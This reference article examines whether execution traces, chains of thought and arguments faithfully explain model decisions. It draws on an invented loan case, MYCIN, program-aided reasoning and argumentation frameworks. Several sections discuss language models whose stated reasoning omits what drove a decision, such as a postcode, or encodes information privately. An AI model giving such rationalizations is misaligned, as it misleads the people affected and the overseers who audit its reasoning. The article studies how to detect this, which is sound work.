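# Execution traces and arguments as explanations of model decisions: what they can and cannot guarantee

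## What traces and arguments are, and what a reader might want them to guarantee

Software now helps decide who gets a loan, which patient a doctor sees first and which posts a website removes, and the people affected often want to know why. A system can explain its decision in words in two main ways. An **execution trace** is a human-readable record of the steps the system took, or supposedly took, to reach the decision. An **argument** is a reason for or against the decision, whether or not the system used it. The expert systems of the 1970s could print the hand-written rules they had applied. Some other systems compute a verdict from a graph of arguments that attack and support one another. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, produce both kinds of text. With these models, the link between the text and the decision is hardest to establish.

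Take an invented case. A bank screens loan applications with a language model. One applicant earns 2,500 a month, already pays 950 a month on other debts and wants to borrow 12,000. The model refuses and gives this trace:

1. The applicant's income is 2,500 a month.
2. Existing repayments come to 950 a month, or 38% of income.
3. The bank's limit is 35%.
4. The applicant is over the limit, so the answer is no.

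On another run, the model again refuses the application but gives arguments instead. Two favour refusal: repayments already take up 38% of the applicant's income, and the applicant missed two card payments last year. Two count against it: the applicant has had the same employer for nine years and has enough savings to cover six months of instalments.

Both explanations read well, and the applicant might accept either, but neither includes the applicant's postcode, which affected the decision. Changing only the postcode, to one two miles away, makes the model approve the loan.

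*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of eight language models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. The study found biases that the models' explanations did not mention. These included familiar biases, such as gender, race and religion, and less familiar ones, such as Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing.

A **chain of thought** is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. A **self-explanation** is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer, usually written after the answer, though some authors count chains of thought as self-explanations too. A **rationalization** is an explanation written to fit a decision that came about in some other way. If the postcode determined the decision and the model then wrote four steps about repayments to justify it, the trace is a rationalization,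 even if every step is true.

### Five things an explanation might guarantee

The applicant, the loan officer and a regulator may each want something different from these texts, and the literature has no agreed list of what they might want. The five claims below are this reference's own checklist, and other authors divide the subject differently.

**Execution** is the claim that the steps shown really ran. For the trace to pass, the system must have divided 950 by 2,500 and compared the result with 35%. A conventional program that logs each operation as it runs can more or less guarantee this by design. A language model can write the sentence about the limit without making the comparison, because such sentences tend to follow such figures. This requirement mostly doesn't apply to arguments, since an argument need not be part of the process that produced the decision.

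A model can also run steps that make no difference to its decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses the example of the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine whose inventor, Wolfgang von Kempelen, opened the cabinet to show audiences the gears inside. The gears were real, but a chess master hidden behind them chose the moves. **Dependence** is the claim that the decision would have changed if the steps or reasons shown had been suitably different. To test it on the loan, someone could cut the applicant's repayments to 700 a month, or 28% of income, and run the model again. If the model still refuses the loan, the refusal didn't depend on the steps about repayments.

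Suppose instead that the model now approves. Then the decision did depend on the repayments, as the trace said, but the postcode mattered too. **Completeness** is the claim that the explanation leaves out no factor that affected the decision, and both loan explanations fail it. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that completeness alone is easy to achieve, because an explanation that repeats the whole input word for word omits nothing in the input but doesn't show which parts mattered.

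**Meaning** is the claim that the words refer to what the reader thinks they refer to. A customer who reads "the bank's limit" will think of a rule in a lending manual, but the model may produce the phrase whenever an application resembles ones that banks have turned down. Šekrst and Geld raise a similar concern about tools that translate a network's internal states into English. A sentence can contain enough information to identify one internal state among all the others and still misdescribe what that state does.

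Finally, **correctness** means that the reasons are true and the decision is right. Anyone with the bank file can check whether repayments come to 38% of income without knowing anything about the model. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes the same distinction for citations. A model can cite a source that supports its answer without having drawn the answer from that source, a problem the paper calls "post-rationalization". Conversely, an explanation can be an accurate account of a bad decision, such as refusing an applicant because of their postcode.

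A reader of a trace mostly wants the first four of these, and a reader of an argument can get quite far with correctness alone. This is the appeal of *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), which proposes treating a model's self-explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as accounts of how the model reasoned. In medicine, for instance, the model would set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The paper also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is somewhat at odds with this proposal. A loan officer can confirm the two missed card payments from the file, whatever process produced the refusal, but that check won't reveal any influence the postcode had on the decision.

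### Faithful and plausible

Most of the research uses two coarser terms, faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates them, where earlier papers had often conflated them. An explanation is **faithful** if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and **plausible** if it convinces people. A fully faithful trace would need execution, dependence, completeness and meaning from the checklist, but not correctness. Plausibility is not on the checklist because an explanation can convince people while failing all five.

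They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A less plausible explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

People's ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations improve people's work does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the important words in a text, but highlights random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing and so make better decisions, even though the highlights never reflect how the model reached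 its output.

In recent experiments, the two qualities have moved in opposite directions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain their decisions by proposing an edit to the input that would change the outcome. When the prompt guided them with rationales, the models proposed smaller edits that agreed better with human judgement about what mattered but changed the model's own decision less often. Larger models did better on both counts, so improving one quality doesn't have to worsen the other.

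Faithfulness also comes in degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of a model's internal workings. An approximation loses information, so the explanation will fail to match the process on some inputs, and a patient critic will find one. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that the field had spent too long collecting such counterexamples. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input. Regions matter because the loan trace, for example, could be a decent guide to the bank's decisions in most postcodes but a bad one in a few, and an average over all applicants would hide those few.

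One way to measure an explanation's faithfulness is **simulatability**, or how well a reader of the explanation can predict what the system will do on other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave models' self-explanations to other models and had them make such predictions. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. Self-explanations therefore do carry information about behaviour, but the other two thirds of those predictions stayed wrong, and they could easily include cases where a model used a postcode that its explanation didn't mention.

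### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token in the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each list and then transforms the result. The list for a token at a given layer is called an **activation**. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks the next token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) describes this design, the transformer, layer by layer.

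Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compress this into one line. If M is the model, then each round does this:

new text = old text + M(old text)

Here the plus sign means "append". Only the text carries over from one round to the next. Real systems also store some intermediate numbers to save time, but the model could recompute them from the text. The paper compares this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board each time. The person would write down what the next round needs, perhaps a partial result, an abbreviation or a private code, and would have no reason to write down the thinking that produced it.

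Their worked example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program writes one number per round and reads the earlier ones back. To reach 42, it computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. It needs every earlier number but never writes down this calculation, so a reader could only guess the rule from the list. The text is incomplete even though the computation depends on it. If the program also adds 10 to each number when it writes and subtracts 10 when it reads, the list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The arithmetic still works, but a reader who takes the numbers at face value will misunderstand them.

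In the loan case, the postcode is in the text from the first round, so the model can use it in every round. But nothing in the mechanism forces the model to mention the postcode in the tokens it writes along the way.

Levy and colleagues conclude flatly that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation of the computation. The whiteboard and Catalan number examples support a weaker claim, that a text *can* drive a computation without describing it. Experiments are needed to show whether, and how often, language models use words in private senses. The paper itself acknowledges that training on enormous amounts of human writing may make models more likely to use words in roughly their ordinary sense, since a private code would take extra work.

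### Explaining before the answer or after it

In their 2024 paper, Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A text has **explanatory faithfulness** if it reflects the model's decision process. It has **causal faithfulness** if the model's answer also causally depends on the text.

A text written after the answer can only have the explanatory kind. The formal sketch in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the reason visible. Let X be the loan application, Y the decision and Z the explanation:

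Y = f(X, U₁)

Z = g(X, Y, U₂)

U₁ and U₂ stand for hidden influences such as the model's general tendencies and the randomness of sampling. Z does not occur in the first line. By the time the model writes its first word about repayments, "refuse" is already on the page, and no later token can reach back and alter it. (The *request* for an explanation can matter if it comes before the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking models to explain themselves affects how accurately they predict.)

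The later text could still be an accurate report. In each round the model recreates exactly the same internal states over the earlier text, including those that led to "refuse", so the information needed for an accurate account is available. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models use it. They cite an argument that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, with no separate information about how it reached that prediction. Ambsdorf makes the weaker claim that when the explanation comes after the prediction, the structure of the system does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

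Causal faithfulness becomes possible when the model writes its reasoning before it decides. The decision is then Y = f(X, Z, U₁), where the reasoning text Z is one of the inputs. X, including the postcode, is also an input, so the model may rely on Z heavily, slightly or not at all. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but that a model can also keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on its answer.

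In a stricter design described by Ambsdorf, one model writes an explanation and a separate model predicts the answer from the explanation alone. This lowered accuracy by only about a quarter of a percent on one dataset of sentence pairs, but on a dataset with more possible answers another team saw both accuracy and explanation quality drop significantly. In the loan example, the second model would not receive the postcode and would have to base its decision on the text. The first model would still receive it and could write a harsher text because of it, so the explanation could be incomplete even though the decision depends on it.

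Explanations written before the answer are not reliably more accurate than those written after it. Siegel and colleagues inserted random words into test questions and measured the correlation between how far a word shifted the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned that word, with zero meaning no relationship. For the largest Llama 2 model, explanations written after the answer scored 0.41 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and those written before it scored 0.30. On common-sense multiple choice, the scores were 0.08 and 0.04. Explanations written first scored higher only on spotting which of two sentences defies common sense, at 0.24 against 0.17. Llama 2 is an old model and all the correlations are modest, but they don't support the idea that a chain of thought is more truthful just because it comes first.

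### Which evidence bears on which claim

No single method tests all five claims, and most are better at refuting a claim than establishing it. For example, finding that a model used a postcode its explanation left out disproves completeness, but a thousand tests that find no omission only make an omission less likely.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Analysis of a system's design | Execution, and dependence where the design leaves no other route to the decision |
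| Experiments that change the input and check the stated reasons | Dependence on a given factor, and gaps in completeness |
| Experiments that change the written reasoning and watch the answer | Dependence of the answer on the text itself |
| Comparison with a network's internal states | Meaning, and sometimes execution |
| Deployed systems and the law | Which records exist and who can demand them; mostly a matter of execution |
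| Experiments with people who read arguments for both sides | Correctness, through whether readers end up with the right answer |
| Rankings against other types of explanation, such as scores for parts of the input | Often plausibility or simulatability, which bear on the five claims only indirectly |

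## Systems that run the steps they show

MYCIN is the standard example of an expert system that prints its rules as explanations. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections. It used hundreds of rules, written with medical specialists, to work out which organisms were likely and which drugs to recommend.

Its explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a look back by members of the project, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The researchers agreed at their weekly meetings that an English version of the rule would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY and added another called HOW.

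### From a rule to a sentence

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how MYCIN produced the English. Authors composed every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, and each function had a template with blanks. RULE009, for example, covers organisms that are gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and round. It ends with this instruction:

`(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`

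The template for CONCLUDE tells the program how to read each item:

| Slot | In RULE009 | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Context | the organism under discussion | the thing the conclusion is about |
| Parameter | IDENTITY | the attribute the rule settles |
| Value | NEISSERIA | the proposed value of that attribute |
| Tally | calculated during the consultation | how certain the rule's conditions are |
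| Certainty factor | 800, printed as .8 | how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold |

The program uses this to print that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is Neisseria. The wording depends on the certainty factor, so .6 becomes "suggestive evidence" and .1 or .2 becomes "weakly suggestive evidence".

MYCIN therefore executes the same LISP expression to reach a conclusion and translates it to explain that conclusion, so changing 800 to 300 in the expression changes both the reasoning and the explanation. Because the program generates the text from the code, the two agree by construction. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) contrasts this with "canned text", where a programmer writes an English description of each part of a program and stores it alongside the code. Programmers can change the code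 and forget to update the description, so nobody can guarantee that the two agree.

MYCIN's guarantee was still incomplete. Its explanation routines could read the rules but not the rule interpreter, which selects the rule to try next. Scott and colleagues instead built the programmers' understanding of the interpreter into a set of "specialists", each of which answered one type of question. If somebody later changed the interpreter without updating a specialist, that specialist's answers could stop matching the program's behaviour, just as canned text can.

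### WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could conclude something about identity. If a rule had a condition that MYCIN knew nothing about, settling that condition became a new goal, which the program pursued by trying further rules or by asking the doctor. Along the way it built a **history tree**, a record of every goal with the questions it had asked, the rules it had tried, and the reason for each rule's failure if it failed. One branch of the tree in Scott and colleagues' example looks like this:

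- Goal: the identity of organism 1. MYCIN tries RULE003, which needs the organism's category.
  - Goal: the category of organism 1. MYCIN tries RULE037, which needs to know where the patient caught the infection.
    - Goal: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule can settle this, so MYCIN puts question 15 to the doctor.

When the doctor answers question 15 by typing WHY, the program first restates the request, since "why" can mean several things. It then goes up one level in the tree and prints RULE037, separating the conditions it has already established from the one still open. It has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae,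 a large family of bacteria that includes E. coli, and weak evidence (.1) that it is Pseudomonas aeruginosa.

A second WHY goes up another level to show why the category matters, which is that RULE003 uses it to find the organism's identity. MYCIN has already established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism also matches at least one member of its category on a further property, RULE003 gives strong evidence (.9) for the matching members.

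HOW goes back down the tree. The program numbers each statement in its answers, and the doctor can ask how it established any of them. For "facultative", it shows RULE027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. Every value in the tree comes from a rule or from the doctor, so a user who keeps asking can trace any conclusion to something a person typed in.

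The tree also records why MYCIN did not use certain rules. In one of the sample dialogues, the doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. Only RULE033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and the program never tried it because one of its conditions, that the organism is round, was already false. In another dialogue, MYCIN skipped RULE112 because using it would have been circular. MYCIN needed the category to find the identity, but RULE112 needed the identity to find the category. The program offers to print this circle of reasoning. The loan trace has no comparable record of what the model considered and dropped.

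Some of the printouts let a reader work out dependence without running anything again. In the same example, the doctor had suggested E. coli with a certainty of .3. RULE021 brought the running total to .47, RULE084 to .55 and RULE003 to .74. The total for another organism, Bacteroides, was .7. Without RULE003, E. coli would have stayed at .55 and Bacteroides would have come out ahead. (The prescription might not have changed, because MYCIN tried to choose drugs that covered all the likely organisms.)

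Execution is thus close to guaranteed, and anyone can test dependence by removing a rule or changing an answer. Completeness is largely assured too, because the program draws conclusions only from its rules and the doctor's answers. If a lender used a program like MYCIN and the applicant's postcode affected the result, the postcode would have to appear in a rule, and a user could find that rule by typing HOW enough times.

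The published dialogues alone can't prove all this. In one, RULE037 fails because of its first clause, which requires that the category of the organism is not yet known. The WHY answer described above shows the same rule without that clause. Someone may have edited the rule between the two sessions, or the display may have dropped the clause. Scott and colleagues don't comment on the difference. Settling such a question requires inspecting the program, which is at least possible with a rule-based system.

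### What a faithful trace leaves out

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He found that MYCIN's explanations helped students surprisingly little. His paper *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* analyzes this problem, and one of its examples is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under eight.

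MYCIN can print this rule but can't justify it, because the program doesn't contain the reasons behind it. The drug binds in growing bones and teeth, which permanently discolours the teeth, and doctors consider that an unacceptable side effect. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule, for instance when a child has an infection that could be fatal and discoloured teeth are the lesser harm. MYCIN's printout doesn't show that the rule has this kind of exception.

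The explanation is faithful even though it omits the reason for the rule. The discoloured teeth played no part in MYCIN's computation, so a faithful trace should leave them out. However, the explanation lacks support for correctness. The causal chain influenced the people who wrote the rule, but they left it out of the system and may not have kept it in mind themselves. Clancey reports that when he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or gave slow, tentative justifications that clearly weren't steps they had consciously taken.

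A justification also has no natural stopping point. One could go on to explain how the drug binds and which ions are involved. Most readers are satisfied with "it discolours the teeth" because they already know why people don't want black teeth. A satisfying justification also need not be true. Medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Clancey notes that biological research has discredited this account, though it remains a useful way to remember the rule.

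His second complaint is about strategy, the plan that determines what the program asks first. RULE535, the alcoholism rule, has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, the rule gives some evidence for two organisms, pneumococcus (.3) and E. coli (.2). The printout lists the conditions as if they were all of the same kind, but Clancey shows that they do three different jobs. Only the fifth is medical evidence for these organisms. The first three set the context, and their order makes MYCIN establish that there is meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial, and do both before it considers particular bacteria. This order follows a sensible plan, from the general to the specific, but the program has no statement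 of that plan to print. The fourth condition, on age, stops the program from asking whether a small child drinks alcohol.

A student reading the rule could easily conclude that alcoholism predisposes people to this infection only from age 18, but the rule's author had only assumed that younger patients aren't alcoholics. As written, the rule never fires for a 16-year-old alcoholic. Clancey thinks the program should treat that assumption as a fallible social fact with its own certainty factor.

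Other parts of the order are arbitrary. MYCIN tries the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which is the order in which its authors entered them. It asks about alcoholism before steroids, for example, only because rule 535 comes before rule 543.

Clancey's examples also show that a rule trace does little to make clear what its terms mean. The program's knowledge does not include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium. The term "significant" was supposed to mark organisms worth treating, but rule writers used it for whatever they needed, and it gradually came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. In MYCIN's causal rules, a figure like the .8 generally combines probability with how serious it would be to miss the diagnosis. Doctors may therefore misread it as a probability alone, even though the trace prints exactly the number the program used.

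MYCIN had no way to record any of this, so Clancey reorganised its knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN. In NEOMYCIN, general instructions such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them" are separate rules, which the program follows when deciding what to consider next. A printout of the strategy therefore shows instructions that the program ran. Extracting the plan from the old rules took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote them, which suggests how much the traces had left out.

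### Fidelity against readability

Swartout encountered similar problems with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that adjusted doses of a heart drug. It could print a trace of the steps it had taken for a patient, and the traces were accurate but hard to read. In one example, the patient has an underactive thyroid, which makes the drug more dangerous. The trace shows that the program added the condition to one list, removed it from a second, set a reduction factor to 0.67 and added the condition to a third list. Three of these steps are record-keeping, and the reader has to guess from the 0.67 that the program is about to cut the dose, which is the medically important point.

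In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which the program could explain. Others wanted a justification, which it couldn't give. For example, they asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. The reason was that the patient was due to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. A third group of questions concerned meaning. One user didn't know whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but steady, and Swartout had to explain that it did.

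To answer the second kind of question, he built XPLAIN, a system that writes the advisory program. It starts from medical facts, such as that high calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacing, and principles for turning such facts into treatment steps. As it writes the code, it records which fact and which principle led to each piece. When a doctor asks why the advisor is checking calcium, the system looks up the current step in this record and finds the medical reason. The justification is therefore also an execution trace, but of XPLAIN rather than the advisor. It is reliable evidence that the stated fact led to the code, though the fact could still be wrong.

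Swartout's later work made this a general requirement. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) calls it **fidelity**, which means much the same as faithfulness. To ensure fidelity, the program must generate its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve the problem.

A faithful explanation can leave things out. Their own example is a program that advises people on improving their LISP code and recommends replacing one command with another. Its knowledge base contains many differences between the two commands, but the program mentions only that the new one applies more generally, because that difference affects how easy the code is to maintain. It also defines a term if its record of the user suggests that they won't know it. The program selects what to say in order to persuade the user, which is an explicit goal in its plan for the text,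 but every sentence still comes from knowledge the program uses.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argue that selection is not enough, because traces suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. An effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information to support the result, so explaining is a separate problem to solve.

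*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguishes the *line of reasoning*, which the system followed, from the *line of explanation*, which a second process constructs afterwards. This second process takes some elements of the line of reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them. Wick suggests that if the original strategy is too complicated for the user, the explainer could substitute one that is easier to understand. He points out that human experts do much the same, because they remember only fragments of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbooks and general knowledge.

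That is a fair description of human experts, but it is as much an argument against the method as for it. An explanation that replaces the real strategy with an easier one is a rationalization, even if well meant. For example, an applicant who was refused because of their postcode, but was given a sensible argument about repayments, may pay off a debt and then be refused again because of the postcode.

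Wick's proposal is more useful for checking correctness. He imagines a system that has learned some of its rules from experience, so nobody is sure they are sound. A separate process tries to justify each use of those rules from other knowledge. It may fail in some cases, and those failures would point to exceptions the learning had missed. The explanation can serve as a check here because it is independent of the reasoning.

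The disagreement is partly about audience. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, list four functions of explanations: finding errors while building a system, assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading them to accept unexpected advice, and teaching them. Debugging plainly needs the line of reasoning. For teaching, a reconstruction may be better, provided it is true of the disease. The two in the middle are where a reconstruction can do damage, because a user who feels assured about "the reasoning" will suppose that the explanation describes it. (Ye and Johnson later compared traces, justifications and accounts of strategy by their effect on users.)

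A system could also print both the rules that produced the result and the medical case for it, labeling each separately. Swartout's XPLAIN comes close to this. This approach only works when a system has a readable line of reasoning to print, and the systems that replaced rule-based programs usually don't.

### Readable programs with trained parts

Researchers have tried to recover some of MYCIN's transparency by giving neural networks a readable structure. A neural module network answers a question by assembling small networks, called modules, into a program. For the question "Are there two dogs in the picture?", the program might be:

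`equals(count(find(dogs)), 2)`

The system runs these modules in this order, so the program is an accurate trace of the steps, but the modules' names don't guarantee what each step does. People chose the names, and the modules learned their behaviour through training, which in the basic version rewards only the right final answer. A reader will assume from the names that `find` marks the dogs in the picture and `count` counts the marks. If `find` instead marks a dog and a cushion, and `count` has learned to compensate, the answer is still right and nothing in the training will correct either module.

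*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) compared the intermediate outputs of such networks with the outputs expected from the modules' names. It used one dataset of statements about pairs of photographs and another of questions about passages of text. The outputs often differed from the expected ones, even though the networks answered well.

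Two features of the design made it easier for modules to depart from their named tasks. Some modules were flexible enough to do work that belonged to others. The representation of a word such as "dogs" also contained information from the rest of the sentence, so a module meant to find dogs could begin answering the whole question. When the researchers used simpler modules, removed that context from the words and trained the modules on examples of correct intermediate outputs, the modules came much closer to doing what their names suggest, and accuracy fell only slightly.

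This system clearly met the checklist's requirement for execution but failed the one for meaning. MYCIN had a milder form of this problem with the word "significant", but a reader could look up every rule that used it. A reader can check a trained module only by running it on examples and comparing the results with its name. Jacovi and Goldberg warn more generally that calling a model inherently interpretable is a claim that someone has to verify before anyone relies on it.

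### Programs that language models write

A different kind of hybrid keeps the neural network out of the program altogether. A language model reads a question and writes a program or a formal statement of the problem, and a conventional piece of software then runs or solves it. Take this invented problem: a shop has 48 apples, sells a quarter of them in the morning and sells a quarter of what is left in the afternoon. How many remain? A model might write:

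```
apples = 48
sold_morning = apples / 4
left_at_noon = apples - sold_morning
sold_afternoon = left_at_noon / 4
left_at_closing = left_at_noon - sold_afternoon
```

An interpreter, the software that executes such code, then calculates 12, 36, 9 and finally 27. These steps explain the result as well as MYCIN's do, from the first line of the program to the answer. They all ran, and if any of them had given a different value, the answer would have been different. The interpreter is never given the question, so nothing outside the program can affect the result.

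**The guarantee does not cover the earlier step, in which the model turns the question into a program.** Suppose the model misreads the problem and writes the fourth line as `sold_afternoon = apples / 4`. The interpreter calculates 12 instead of 9, and the answer comes out as 24. The trace still records the calculation perfectly, but the calculation is wrong, and the variable names look as sensible as before. A reader can catch the error by comparing the program with the question, which is easy for five lines about apples but harder for two hundred lines about a tax return.

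The program also doesn't show why the model wrote these lines and not others. A model that had already arrived at 27 could write only `left_at_closing = 27`, and the interpreter would run that too. In the loan case, the model could write one program with a repayment limit of 35% for an applicant from one postcode and another with a limit of 40% for an applicant two miles away. Each program, read alone, is a clear and fully executed argument about repayments, so the bank would notice the different limits only by comparing them. The bank could avoid this problem by fixing the program in advance and letting the model fill in only the income and the repayments, but it would then more or less be writing rules by hand again.

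Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built such a system for several kinds of problem. The model translates the question into a mixture of English sub-questions and formal code, and a solver suited to the task then produces the answer. They state that the guarantee covers only the second stage and that the translation remains opaque. The system was more accurate than ordinary chains of thought on nine of ten benchmarks. The relative gains were 6.3% on mathematical word problems, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on questions that combine several facts and 21.4% on working out family relationships.

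So transparency needn't reduce accuracy, at least where the task suits a solver, as arithmetic does. In *PAL: Program-aided Language Models*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, on a standard set of school word problems. Codex solved 72.0% when it wrote programs for an interpreter to run and 65.6% when it reasoned in ordinary text. When the problems used much larger numbers, it solved about 61% with programs and 23% with text. Newer models solve such problems easily, so the size of the gap means little now.

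In another test from the same paper, which has held up better, Codex wrote the same kind of program and then stated the result itself, without an interpreter. Accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.0% to 23.2%. The text was of the same kind in both conditions, and a reader would have found it equally convincing, but the program's lines produced the answer only when the interpreter ran them. A program in a model's output is therefore an execution trace only if something executed it; otherwise it is more text for the model to continue from.

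Many questions can't be answered by calculation alone. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, a program needs the pear's density, and unless the system looks it up, the model has to supply a figure from its training. The solver compares whatever two numbers it receives. The trace shows which figure the answer depended on, so a reader can check it, but running the program gives no evidence that the figure is correct.

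### One recorded call for each sub-question

If no solver can handle a problem, a system can still break it into parts and have a language model handle each part separately. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called factored decomposition. A model first writes a list of sub-questions, then answers each one in a new call that contains none of the surrounding discussion. It produces the overall answer in a final call that contains the sub-questions and their answers.

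For the loan, the sub-questions might be what share of income goes on repayments, whether the applicant has missed any payments and how long their savings would last. Ordinary software makes the calls and can log the exact input and output text of each, just as it can log an AI agent's actions. The log establishes that these calls took place with these inputs and outputs, but doesn't show what the model did inside each call.

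Isolating a step can guarantee that it doesn't use a particular factor, which a single chain of thought can't do because the whole application is always in view. For example, a separate call that contains only two figures and a request for a percentage can't use the postcode. The design guarantees this for one factor in one step, and a regulator could confirm it from the log.

The first and last calls are harder to secure. The first call reads the whole application, like the first model in Ambsdorf's two-model design, and may choose different sub-questions for different postcodes. If the last call also receives the application, it can ignore the collected answers. Withholding the application prevents this, but then the last call can lack information it needs if the sub-questions were poorly chosen.

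Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that decomposing questions made the stated reasoning more faithful on several measures, but only sometimes came close to the accuracy of an ordinary chain of thought. Splitting a question into isolated pieces removes context that helps a model answer. That context can also influence the answer without being recorded, which the isolation is meant to prevent, so a designer can't expect to recover all of the accuracy without letting some of the unrecorded influences back in.

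## Decisions computed from arguments for and against

The first section gave two arguments for refusing the loan and two against, but no rule for weighing them, and nothing showed how the model got from there to "refuse". Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of logic-based AI, write such rules. They represent the arguments as points in a graph, with links for the conflicts between them, and calculate which arguments to accept. If a system derives its decision from that calculation, the arguments are also an execution trace.

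### Which arguments stand

Most of this work builds on a framework that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It has only two ingredients, a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. Take three invented arguments about the loan:

- A: The bank should approve, because the applicant's savings would cover six months of instalments.
- B: Those savings are not available, because they secure another loan.
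- C: The other loan ended last month, so the savings are free.

*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) gives the standard definitions. A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member attacks another. It **defends** an argument if its members attack every attacker of that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is **admissible**. For example, suppose argument B attacks argument A, argument C attacks B, and there are no other attacks. A alone is not admissible, because it does not attack B, but A and C together are.

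An admissible set that contains every argument it defends is called complete. The smallest complete set is the **grounded extension**. To find it, a program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds the arguments those defend, and repeats until nothing changes. It accepts C in the first round and A in the second. A complete set that is not part of a larger complete set is a **preferred extension**, and a graph can have several.

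Borg and Bex adapt an example from a system that helps the Netherlands Police identify fraudulent webshops. Someone has complained about a shop with a suspicious web address. Whether the shop counts as fraudulent depends on two disputes. The complaint may have been retracted, but the police know the owner, which counts against accepting the retraction. The address may be registered with the chamber of commerce, but the registration was recently withdrawn. In each dispute the opposing arguments attack each other, so neither wins outright.

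The grounded extension therefore contains four undisputed facts and no verdict of fraud. There are four preferred extensions, one for each way of settling the two disputes, and only one of them includes fraud. A cautious user who accepts only what appears in all four would not call the shop fraudulent, but a bolder user who accepts anything that appears in at least one could. The decision therefore also depends on the rule for reading the graph, called its **semantics**, which a printout of the arguments and attacks does not include.

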